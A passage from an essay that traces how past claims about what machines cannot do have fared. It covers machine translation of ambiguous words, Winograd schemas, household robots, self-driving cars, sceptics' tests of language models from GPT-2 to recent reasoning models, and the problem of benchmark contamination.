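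Dreyfus had evidence for this approach in 1965, when he observed in a footnote that wherever anyone had compared programs with and without heuristics, in checkers, logic, pattern recognition and chess, the ones without had done as well or better. He used this as a strong argument against Simon's programme of imitating human thought, but he did not ask whether programs without heuristics, on much faster computers, might produce the champion that Simon had promised.

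Go is a partial exception, because search alone was not enough and the winning program learned something like a player's judgment of positions. But it did not have to judge them as a person does. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move that its network gave a probability of about one in ten thousand of being chosen by a human, and professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. In 2017 DeepMind trained a new version, AlphaGo Zero, without any human games. It won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

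## What happened to the claims about translation, common sense and driving?

Chess and Go have exact rules, but nobody has exact rules for translating a letter, following a conversation or crossing a busy junction. Hubert Dreyfus thought digital computers had no prospect of handling everyday language. Other writers argued similarly that particular tasks require everyday knowledge, which no computer can have because nobody can write it down.

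### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had organised the first international conference on machine translation, came to think that his colleagues were pursuing an unattainable goal. He argued in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) that machines could not match a qualified translator without human help. Six years later, a critical report led American agencies to cut their spending on the field.

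Bar-Hillel's example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short passage in which a boy called Little John looks for his toy box, finds it and is happy. Bar-Hillel supposed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. He wrote that anyone who knows English well picks the enclosure automatically, but that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do so.

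Bar-Hillel reasoned that a reader knows a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen but small enough to fit inside a playpen. Neither the passage nor a dictionary contains this information. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested that anyone who looks at enough of the surrounding words can work out what a word means. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only of intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. He added that a program relying on neighbouring words would translate "pen" the same way in "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen".

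Colleagues asked Bar-Hillel why nobody could simply give the machine the knowledge. He answered that this would take "a universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. People work out such facts when they need them. He granted that a machine might make the same inferences, but said nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it do so when a person would.

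Bar-Hillel's claim varies in strength. Twice in the paper he rules out fully automatic high-quality translation only for "the foreseeable future", which is hard to reconcile with "imaginable". Elsewhere, *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation* (Nirenburg, 1996) quotes him as writing that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. He advised building machines that help translators and keeping a human editor, and this advice worked well for decades.

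Some people doubted Bar-Hillel's example itself. Ellis (1959), in *Human Translateability Test*, read the sentence alone to eight people, and it baffled them; one asked whether "pen" meant a penitentiary. When they heard the whole passage, all eight immediately said "play-pen", though some later allowed that it could be a pig-pen if John lived on a farm. Ellis concluded that the passage was not a fair test. But Bar-Hillel had predicted this instant agreement, and a pig-pen is still an enclosure, not a writing pen.

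### Later machines and ambiguous words

*You, human* (Farrell, 2024) reports a professional translator's test of the passage on three systems. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, translated "pen" into Italian as *penna*, a writing pen, while Google Translate and DeepL both chose *recinto*, an enclosure. Farrell denies that this refutes Bar-Hillel, because the programs rely on which words occur together and have no concept of size. He may be right about how they work, but Bar-Hillel's 1960 claim was that no program could pick the right meaning, and two of the three avoided the writing-pen meaning.

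A better objection is that getting one sentence right proves little. A program choosing between two meanings will often be right by luck, and this passage has been in print, with its answer, for more than sixty years. Bar-Hillel expected that some arbitrary trick might handle his sentence and then fail on the next one.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025) added 1,200 test sentences in *The Box is in the Pen*, which reports experiments from 2020. They wrote Chinese sentences in pairs that share an ambiguous word. In one pair, the same word describes an army attacking an enemy building and a person working for two years until a technical problem is solved. The researchers gave each model a right and a wrong English translation of each sentence and checked which one it rated as more probable. Guessing would score 50%, and the better of two translation models scored 60.1%.

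The model did worse on pairs. In 69% of them it chose the same meaning for both sentences, whatever the context, which implies that it got both right only about a quarter of the time. So in 2020 a standard translation network still had Bar-Hillel's problem. But He and colleagues found that accuracy rose with more training data and had not levelled off at nine million sentence pairs, the most they had. BERT, which was trained on ordinary text rather than translations, picked the sensible English sentence 71% of the time, though on a slightly different test.

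General language models then caught up with the specialised translation systems. *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) compared seven of them with leading translation systems on ambiguous words. The language models matched those systems on two of five language pairs and beat them on two others. Two later studies reused the 1,200 Chinese sentences. *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs* (2025) found that o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, beat the older GPT-4o on ambiguous words, while ordinary models did better on ambiguous grammar. *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found almost no difference between a reasoning model and an ordinary one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both studies used automatic scores that compare a translation with a reference version, rather than counting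 how often a model chose the right meaning, and in one case the second study rated the lower-scoring translation as better.

*WiC is Not WSD* (2026) tested whether models can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where guessing would score about 50%. The best models were right about 98% of the time for "bank" and "crane" but only 76% for "club". *Inspicio* (2026) reviewed earlier work and found that top systems such as GPT-4o came close to programs built specially for the job but still trailed expert human annotators, and had the most trouble with rare and subtle senses. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the gap may have narrowed since.

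People can still find examples that modern systems fail on. The *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) collects them, including a Latin oracle that promises a soldier either a safe return or death in war, depending on where the reader pauses. Most models translated only one of the readings. Ernest Davis (2016) keeps a similar list in *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences*, which covered Google Translate at first and ChatGPT by 2023, and he warns readers not to treat it as a benchmark. Bowman gives the general reason, which is that a system's score on a test built from its own failures is almost no guide to how often it fails elsewhere.

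The claim that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen" has proved false. The forecast for the foreseeable future held for about half a century, which is as long as such a forecast can reasonably be expected to hold. A sceptic can still claim that machines translate without understanding. *Trust, understanding, and machine translation* (Chen, 2023) separates the question of whether machines can translate from whether people should let them, and argues that a translator must understand both languages to deserve trust, which good translations alone do not prove. That is a reason for care when translating a contract or a consent form, but no translation, however good, could be evidence against it.

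### Pronouns and dishes

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, described a conference panel where most of the well-known researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident machines could not do within two years. By his account, the panel was silent at first and then gave two tentative answers. One panellist named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas. The best recent result on these was between 50 and 60%, and the panellist felt sure that nobody would reach 80 or 90% within two years by any technique.

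A Winograd schema is a pronoun puzzle. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. The two versions share nearly all their words, so a program gets little help from counting which words appear together. As with the box and the pen, a person solves the puzzle by knowing how objects fit inside one another. Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed a test made of such puzzles in 2011 and named it after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example in 1972.

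Yudkowsky wrote that a new system reached about 70% within months of the panel. But the best scores were still close to that when the two years ran out, around the end of 2018, so the panellist had been right. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 71% in February 2019. By the end of that year, researchers had written some 44,000 new puzzles and trained a network on them that scored 90% on the old ones. By 2021, DeBERTa had scored 96% on puzzles where BERT had done worse than chance. The original puzzles had been online for years, so models may have seen them in training, which may explain part of the rise. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because GPT-4 scored about 87% in 2023 on the newer and harder collection, where people score about 94%.

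Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel had no real model of progress behind its confidence about the distant future. That is a fair criticism of the panelists who said nothing. The two who answered each committed to a task and a date, and both were right, since no robot was putting away people's dishes in 2018 either.

The dishwasher claim lasted longer. In January 2026 Figure, an American robot maker, released a video of a humanoid robot emptying and reloading a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen in about four minutes, with nobody controlling it. If the video is a fair record, a robot has now done the chore, in one kitchen that the company chose. Unfamiliar homes are harder for robots. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, showed in 2025 that its robots could tidy homes that were not in their training data, though they often made mistakes. When 1X began taking orders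 for its $20,000 household robot Neo that October, it said human operators would remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned. By early 2026 companies could demonstrate housework, but none had shown a robot that did it dependably in ordinary homes.

### A left turn across traffic

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving to illustrate the limits of what computers could take over from workers. Their example was a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic, who has to make sense of moving cars, traffic lights, shopfronts, trees and perhaps a policeman at once. They wrote that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce what the driver does.

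The claim was reasonable in 2004. In March of that year, the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. There was no traffic to turn across, and the best entrant still covered only about seven miles of a course of more than 140. Six years later, Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads in California, with people on board to take over if necessary. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, now runs a city taxi service with nobody at the wheel, which would be impossible without left turns. By its own figures, it gave about 15 million rides in 2025, and early in 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 a week in six American metropolitan areas.

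Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would find the rules for driving. Waymo's engineers instead trained neural networks on recorded and simulated driving to recognise what the sensors pick up and to predict where other road users will go. The economists' mistake was to conclude from the lack of rules that computers could not easily replace drivers, though the word "easily" makes their claim a little less wrong, because the work took more than a decade and billions of dollars.

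Unusual situations still cause trouble for driverless cars. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, human drivers coped, but many Waymo cars stopped in the road because the company's remote staff could not keep up with their requests for confirmation. Optimists also repeatedly predicted driverless cars too early. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have over a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020, but the company gave its first paid rides in June 2025, in Austin, with an employee in each car.

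### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that we know more than we can tell. Most people can recognise a friend's face or keep a bicycle upright, but hardly anyone can explain how. All these claims depend on such knowledge, which is called tacit knowledge. They also depend on the seldom-stated premise that a machine can have only the knowledge somebody has put into words for it.

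Training on examples makes the second premise false. A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of text. In some passages people lose their pens, chew them or run out of ink, and in others a toddler sits in a pen among toys. A network that treats the two kinds of pen alike will predict badly, and each small correction during training pushes it to treat them differently, even if no sentence states that a toy box is bigger than a ballpoint. The usual kind of network also calculates, for every word, how much weight to give each of the other words in the passage, and it keeps track of their order, so it can distinguish "the pen is in the inkstand" from "the inkstand is in the pen."

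Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, illustrate the change with "He saw her duck", followed by a sentence about her fear of a football. A program that applies hand-written rules one sentence at a time may well translate "duck" as the bird. A program that has learned from translated novels how French translators render "duck" when "football" is nearby will translate it as the movement, without being given a rule about footballs.

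Bar-Hillel was right that understanding the sentence takes knowledge from outside the passage, and probably right that nobody could compile that knowledge by hand. Weaver was right that text could be enough, provided the machine had also learned from a vast amount of other text. Bar-Hillel had considered learning too, and an earlier version of his argument, Bar-Hillel (1959), lists "machines that will learn to translate" among the basic problems worth research. But he believed, according to Nirenburg, that only a system of logic could produce the necessary inferences, and he advised against ever letting a machine decide on the basis of frequencies alone. Nirenburg, writing in 1996, also expected the open-endedness of language to defeat statistical methods eventually, although he wondered whether machines might succeed at translation as they had at chess.

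According to an essay in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, the change came when the internet made labelled pictures, voices and texts plentiful. Researchers had first got computers to do things that people can explain, and could now get them to learn things that people know but can't explain.

With this history in mind, the American computer scientist Peter Denning makes the argument again in *Turing's Mistake* (2027), which reached booksellers in July 2026. The book names five kinds of tacit knowledge that machine learning misses: common sense, dealings with other people and the surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. The publisher's summary, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, gives his central reason, which he calls the representation problem. He argues that a computer can work only on what somebody has encoded in physical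 form, and that tacit knowledge is hard to encode. He cites Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to record common sense as separate facts. After forty years it held 25 million entries and still could not make programs into experts, roughly as Bar-Hillel would have predicted.

Cyc is good evidence against writing common sense down but poor evidence against machines learning it. Denning himself says that neural networks develop tacit knowledge that people cannot read, which undermines much of his case. If a machine can hold knowledge that nobody put into words, a violinist's inability to describe her bowing does not stop a robot from learning to bow from recordings of her movements or from practice. Denning accepts that a robot might imitate her but objects that, without a biological body, it could not grasp how she feels when she plays. That may be true, but like Jefferson's claim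 about the sonnet, it can't be tested.

Denning's one testable prediction is that language models will not achieve what he takes to be the aim of Turing's test, thought indistinguishable from human thought. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people held five-minute typed conversations with a person and a model at the same time, and judged GPT-4.5 to be the person 73% of the time. Denning could fairly reply that five minutes of typing covers very little of a culture.

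His argument is strongest for physical skills, though this may be because examples are scarce rather than because the skills themselves resist encoding. People have written about boxes and pens for centuries, and much of that writing is online. Cars can record millions of miles of driving. Almost nobody has recorded the force a hand puts on a wet glass when taking it out of a dishwasher, so robot companies have to collect such records themselves, often by having a person steer the robot through the chore repeatedly.

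## How have claims about the limits of language models fared since 2019?

Claims about the limits of language models are much easier to test than claims about a robot's hands, which require a robot. Critics usually publish the exact prompts that a model failed on, and anyone can try them on a newer one. But sceptics have objected to many apparent refutations since 2019 on the grounds that the newer model had already seen the answers.

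### Marcus's test questions

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 by typing the start of a passage and letting the model continue it. When he put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When he put one cookie on each of four plates, it gave the total as 24. It wrote that a person who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English, and that one from Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. It got about 21% right on a small benchmark that Marcus created.

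Marcus argued that GPT-2 could predict that a number should come next without working out what had happened to the trophies in the prompt. He also treated GPT-2 as a test of John Locke's view that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience, with very little built in. He wrote that the experiment had failed "so far" and that it was time to consider other approaches.

GPT-3 followed a few months later, with about a hundred times as many parameters and roughly eleven times as much training text. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, wrote that the extra text had helped, "but only a bit". In one of their six examples, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 had the person saw the door in half. Marcus and Davis's explanation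 was that such systems learn how people use words but never learn about the world.

Marcus and Davis (2020) also put all 157 of their tests online, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the questions to be hard and dropped any that a game built on GPT-3 answered sensibly. They ran most questions at two settings, and GPT-3 sometimes passed at one and failed at the other. For example, when a table was too wide for a doorway, it suggested sawing the door in half at one setting and taking the table apart at the other. So it could solve the problem, though not dependably. Marcus and Davis had anticipated this, and said the trouble was that nobody knows in advance which wording will get a right answer.

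In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander retyped the questions into a newer version of GPT-3 for Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. The model got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 questions right, depending on how strictly he marked, and four and a half of the six GPT-3 questions. It still lost track of keys the speaker had left in a pub until Alexander rephrased the passage as a direct question.

The blog post *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) raised the suspicion that OpenAI may have added correct answers by hand, after a question that had drawn varied nonsense began to get the same sensible reply every time. Alexander tried a similar new question alongside each of Marcus's and found no sign of hand-added answers.

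Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* quotes a reply in which Marcus accepted that the chance of a right answer had gone up for any given example, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that each new GPT would avoid the last one's blunders, and said that even if it did, this would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence. Alexander largely agreed with the second point. He thought Marcus might be right that the models lacked something, but pointed out that none of the examples had been evidence for it, because a slightly better model of the same kind could handle them.

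### A pushed table and a stubborn man

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT 5000", was "never going to learn" that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He reasoned that no text in the world explains this.

LeCun was clearer than most sceptics. He named the task, included every text-only model however large, said "never" and gave his reason. He was wrong within about a year, when users found in 2023 that GPT-4 correctly predicted that the object would move. The podcast's transcript now explains the matter in text, but GPT-4 hardly needed it, because people often write about drinks that spill when somebody bumps a table. LeCun had assumed, as Yehoshua Bar-Hillel did about the toy box and the pen, that a machine can learn a fact only if somebody has stated it.

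Models could still get this kind of everyday physics wrong. In 2024 Freethink published a question in which a man puts a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a plate, turns the plate upside down several times, and counts the vegetables left on top. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading models of the time, usually answered one or two, although the realistic answer is none. The question includes the details that the man has one arm and is strict about which foods are fruit. These distractions may have caused the errors even if the models could predict that food falls off an overturned plate.

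In March 2023 the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull criticized ChatGPT in *The New York Times*. They wrote that such programs "may well" misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John will not talk to other people. Readers who tried the sentence on ChatGPT soon reported that it gave the correct meaning, that other people cannot reason with John.

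The three also gave a testable reason: people are born with a grammar that limits which languages they can learn, whereas programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages equally easily. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small GPT-2 models on altered versions of English. In one version, the marker for a verb's tense and number came exactly four words after the verb, a rule that no human language is known to use. The models learned the altered versions less well than ordinary English, so the claim of equal ease was false even for GPT-2, a 2019 design. Some versions were only slightly harder, though, so the models' limits are looser than the ones Chomsky attributes to children.

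### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a language model trained on a fact such as "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" often cannot say who the first woman in space was. A person who learned that fact could answer the question.

The researchers invented celebrities, so that no model could have read about them, and trained GPT-3 further on short statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for some celebrities and the description for others. Each group had 30 facts, each in 30 different wordings. They then asked the model for the description given the name, and for the name given the description.

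| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% right | 0.0% right |
| Description, then name | 96.7% right | 0.1% right |

In the reverse direction, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. The researchers tried larger models, a bigger set of facts, and extra celebrities described in both orders so that the model could pick up the pattern, but none of these helped.

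The likely reason is how these models learn. Training on a sentence that begins "Daphne Barrington is the director of" adjusts the model's parameters to make "the director of" more probable after "Daphne Barrington is". The model predicts each word only from the words before it, so this adjustment does not make the name more probable after the description.

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a famous person's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the famous child only 33% of the time, even though they counted one right answer in ten tries as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. They called this evidence tentative because they did not know what text GPT-4 was trained on, and because OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal facts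 about private people.

Later work showed that how well a model recalls a fact in reverse depends on how it is trained. GLM learns partly by filling in gaps, so it uses the words after a gap as well as those before it. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM scored about 80% on a reversal test where Meta's Llama scored 0%. Training Llama to use later words as well raised its score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept the usual training method but gave a model each passage both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. The model did far better on reversal tasks, and it also did better on standard tests than a model that had read the same text only forwards.

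The form of the question also matters. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), models that had learned a fact with the name first could often pick the right name from a multiple-choice list, but could not produce it without the list.

The narrow finding still stands. An ordinary model, trained to predict the next word, generally can't recall a fact in one order if its training text gave the fact only in the other. The title's claim, that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", is much broader, and it is false for GLM and for the models trained on reversed text. Berglund and colleagues reported in the same paper that GPT-4 can reverse a statement perfectly well when the statement is in the prompt, so people who took the title to mean that language models cannot do this were wrong from the start.

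Asking a current model who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is doesn't show whether it can reverse a fact it learned in one order, because so many articles have discussed the example that the fact is now online in both orders.

### Plans, zebras and a grid of cells

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that language models retrieve something that looks like a plan instead of working one out. In a 2024 paper, he and his colleagues wrote that such models "cannot, by themselves, do planning". Their main test was Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the model must rearrange stacked blocks into a given arrangement, moving one block at a time. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems. When the researchers kept the rules but changed the words, so that picking up a block became "attack", ordinary models solved fewer than one in twenty.

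In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Kambhampati's own group found that it solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones, but only 24% of problems that needed 20 steps or more. He regards reasoning models as a different kind of system, so his claim about plain language models survives, but it is now much less relevant to the models people use. In late 2025, *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* reported that GPT-5 solved about as many planning problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planning program. Disguising the words still lowered GPT-5's score, but by less than it had for earlier models.

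The claim of a "hard limit" comes from *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, published by Quanta Magazine in January 2025. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues had given GPT-4 logic puzzles like one from a 1962 magazine, which gives clues about five houses and asks who owns the zebra. GPT-4 solved all the puzzles with two houses and 10% of those with four, but never solved the original. It also got only 4% of products of two four-digit numbers right. The team then trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications. The trained model did well on new problems that resembled the examples, but got only 2% right when one number had four digits and the other three. Dziri thought that a model that truly understood multiplication would have learned the general method.

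These tests dated from early 2023, nearly two years before the article. By the time it appeared, o1 could often multiply numbers of up to about nine digits. In 2024, Yuntian Deng and colleagues had trained even the smallest GPT-2 to multiply nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, first using examples with all the steps written out and then gradually removing the steps. On ZebraLogic, a set of a thousand newly generated zebra puzzles, o1 solved about four in five overall and about 40% of the largest, a group that includes puzzles the size of the original.

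The article also reported a proof by Binghui Peng and colleagues that a one-layer transformer, a simple version of the network behind most language models, cannot solve certain multi-step problems if it has fewer adjustable numbers than the number of bits needed to represent the questions. They later proved a limit for networks with many layers. Peng explained that a larger model can solve harder problems, but the problems can always grow too. This is a strict limit, but something similar is true of any device with finite memory, including a person without paper. Haotian Ye and colleagues proved that a transformer can get past some of these limits by writing out intermediate steps, because each step is then a smaller problem. Quanta Magazine wrote that such methods looked increasingly like short-term fixes. The theorems are still true, but they never implied that language models could not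 solve a puzzle with five houses.

In an April 2024 essay on his website, "What can LLMs never do?", the writer and investor Rohit Krishnan reported that leading models failed at the word-guessing game Wordle and at Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. He thought models lose track of their aim as they work through repeated steps, a problem he called goal drift.

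Krishnan later noted in the comments at Strange Loop Canon that someone had got Anthropic's Claude Opus to run a simpler, one-row relative of the game purely by reasoning in text. Opus was already available when he published the essay, so the success came from a better prompt. Ten months after the essay, a reader reported that DeepSeek's R1 could run the Game of Life itself in a chat. Another reader had DeepSeek play Wordle. It found "color" in three guesses but failed on "vivid" because it wrongly decided that the word could not end in "d" and never corrected this.

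### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They worried that models might have seen the usual mathematics benchmarks in training, so they tested them on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time, and checked every move with a simulator. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In checker jumping, two rows of counters swap places. In river crossing, pairs of people share a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The fourth was Blocksworld.

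The researchers compared reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answer directly. The direct versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning models scored higher on harder ones. On the hardest puzzles every model scored close to zero, and the reasoning models produced shorter reasoning even though they had plenty of their token allowance left.

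The Tower of Hanoi attracted the most attention. Marcus wrote in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Claude solved the seven-disc version less than 80% of the time and almost never solved it with eight discs. He found it embarrassing that expensive systems failed at a puzzle Herbert Simon had solved with a program in 1957. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, told him that putting the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, had not helped.

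The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, appeared within days. Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote it with Claude, which he listed as an author. He later said he meant it as a joke, and some of its arithmetic was wrong, but it made two serious objections.

One objection was that the models had run out of tokens. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the Apple team required the models to write out every move. At about ten tokens a move, 13 discs need some 80,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the team allowed. Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, and the models wrote it correctly.

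Defenders of the paper correctly replied that the limit cannot explain failures at eight discs, which take 255 moves and about 2,500 tokens. Occasional slips do not explain them well either. If Claude finished seven discs 80% of the time and failed only through random slips, it should have finished eight, which takes twice as many moves, about 64% of the time. The sudden drop suggests that it changed its approach. People who read the models' working noticed that the models often decided there were too many moves to list and either looked for a shortcut or stopped. This is still a failure for anyone who needs the moves, but a model that gives up on a long list may know the rule for producing it.

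Lawsen's other objection invalidated part of the results. The Apple team had scored the models as failing river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. In July 2025 a Spanish group published *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, which repeated two of the tests. When the group used only river crossings that had solutions, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. But the models still had trouble at around eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi, even when allowed to work in stages. In the Apple team's tests, Claude had also gone wrong within about five moves on a solvable crossing with three pairs. The team suggested that the web has few examples of that puzzle for a model to learn from.

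Marcus himself acknowledged another weakness, that many people also fail with eight discs. He answered that we build computers to be more reliable than people, and that a system that cannot follow a simple procedure is no substitute for an ordinary program. This is a good reason not to use a language model where an ordinary program would do, but a weaker argument against the model's ability to reason, since the model can write the program.

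The specific claim did not last long. Under Marcus's article, one reader reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved eight discs. Another reported a success with nine, but only at off-peak times. In November 2025 researchers at the company Cognizant solved 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, and told it the method. The model produced every move, but it relied on software that asked for one move at a time and had several copies of the model vote on each.

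The table gives the earliest success reported for each claim. Several successes cover only part of the task.

| Claim | Model tested | Task | Reason offered | First reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus in The Gradient, January 2020 | GPT-2 | Count objects, name a speaker's language | Predicting words is not understanding | 2022 version of GPT-3, on most questions |
| Marcus and Davis, August 2020 | GPT-3 | Continue everyday stories sensibly | It learns about text, not the world | 2022 version of GPT-3, on most questions |
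| LeCun on the Lex Fridman Podcast, January 2022 | None | Know that an object moves with a pushed table | No text explains it | GPT-4, 2023 |
| Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, March 2023 | ChatGPT | Interpret "John is too stubborn to talk to" | No inborn grammar | ChatGPT, the same month |
| Berglund and colleagues, September 2023 | GPT-3, Llama | Recall a fact in the order opposite to training | One-way prediction | GLM, 2023; none for ordinary training on one order |
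| Kambhampati, 2024 | GPT-4 and others | Plan how to rearrange blocks | Models retrieve plans | o1-preview, September 2024, on short plans |
| Krishnan on Strange Loop Canon, April 2024 | Leading models of the day | Run the Game of Life, play Wordle | Goal drift | DeepSeek-R1, early 2025, for the Game of Life; one of two tries at Wordle |
| Dziri in Quanta Magazine, January 2025 | GPT-3, GPT-4 | Multiply long numbers, solve a five-house puzzle | Pattern matching | o1, 2024, on many cases |
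| Apple researchers, June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | List the moves for eight or more discs | No logical process | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2025, by a reader's account |

### Did the models learn the answers?

The sceptics' strongest reply is that a model may pass a published test only because its training data included the answers. When a critic posts a question that a model gets wrong, other people repeat it, explain it and post the answer, and the next model learns from that text. On this view, a question stops being a useful test once it becomes famous, and later successes like those listed above show little about ability.

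Contamination has affected SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects that was for a time the standard measure of how well models write code. A model has to repair the software so that it passes a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, published an audit and stopped reporting scores on it. The leading models it examined could reproduce from memory some of the original human repairs or details of the problem descriptions, so a high score on this benchmark is weaker evidence of skill than it looks.

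But the same audit found errors that made the models look worse. OpenAI's staff examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and judged that about 59% of them had faulty tests, often because the tests rejected correct repairs. Anyone who cited those failures as evidence of the models' limits was partly citing mistakes in the benchmark. So the audit gives no reason to lower every score by some fixed amount.

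Several groups have written new questions, which are a better check for contamination. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a data company, wrote about 1,200 arithmetic word problems to match GSM8K, a widely used set of school problems. Some families of models scored several points lower on the new problems, as expected if their training data had included GSM8K problems, but the frontier models of the time scored about the same on both. The frontier models had probably learned to do school arithmetic, even if they had also memorised some problems.

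Sceptics' claims held up better on harder mathematics, but only for a few months. In March 2025 researchers tested leading reasoning models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. Experts marked the proofs, and most of the models scored under 5%, although they had done well on older contests that asked only for final answers. Four months later, the International Mathematical Olympiad set another six new problems, and unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of them, enough for a gold medal.

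Rewording a known question, as Kambhampati did with his disguised blocks problems, also helps test whether models rely on familiar wording. Models lost a lot of accuracy when the words changed, so part of their earlier success depended on that wording. They have since recovered most of the lost accuracy on problems of moderate length, which they could not have done by remembering the original wording.

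A task with very many right answers is even harder to memorise. *LLM Challenge* tracks one such task, writing a sentence that contains no word found in any translation of the Bible. Kirill Igumenshchev set it after several 2024 models, including GPT-4o and o1, had failed it. A person can do it by thinking of things that did not exist in biblical times, but cannot use common words such as "the" and "because". A stronger version of o1 and newer Claude models managed it with some help, though they often broke the rule by using an old word in a modern sense. GPT-5 Pro once answered with ten made-up words. GPT-6 Astra produced "Microbiologists centrifuge bacteriophages", and Claude 5.5 Opus "Chatbots grepped gigabytes", but by then the page had published dozens of good answers, which the newest models may have read.

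## Has AI done what was said to need originality, empathy or mathematical insight?

Critics who set puzzles for language models mostly asked whether the answer was right, but those who say that machines lack originality, empathy or insight often care more about where the answer came from. A good poem or a comforting message may therefore not change their minds. The same disagreement broke out over mathematics in November 2026, even though a computer can check a proof.

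### Art

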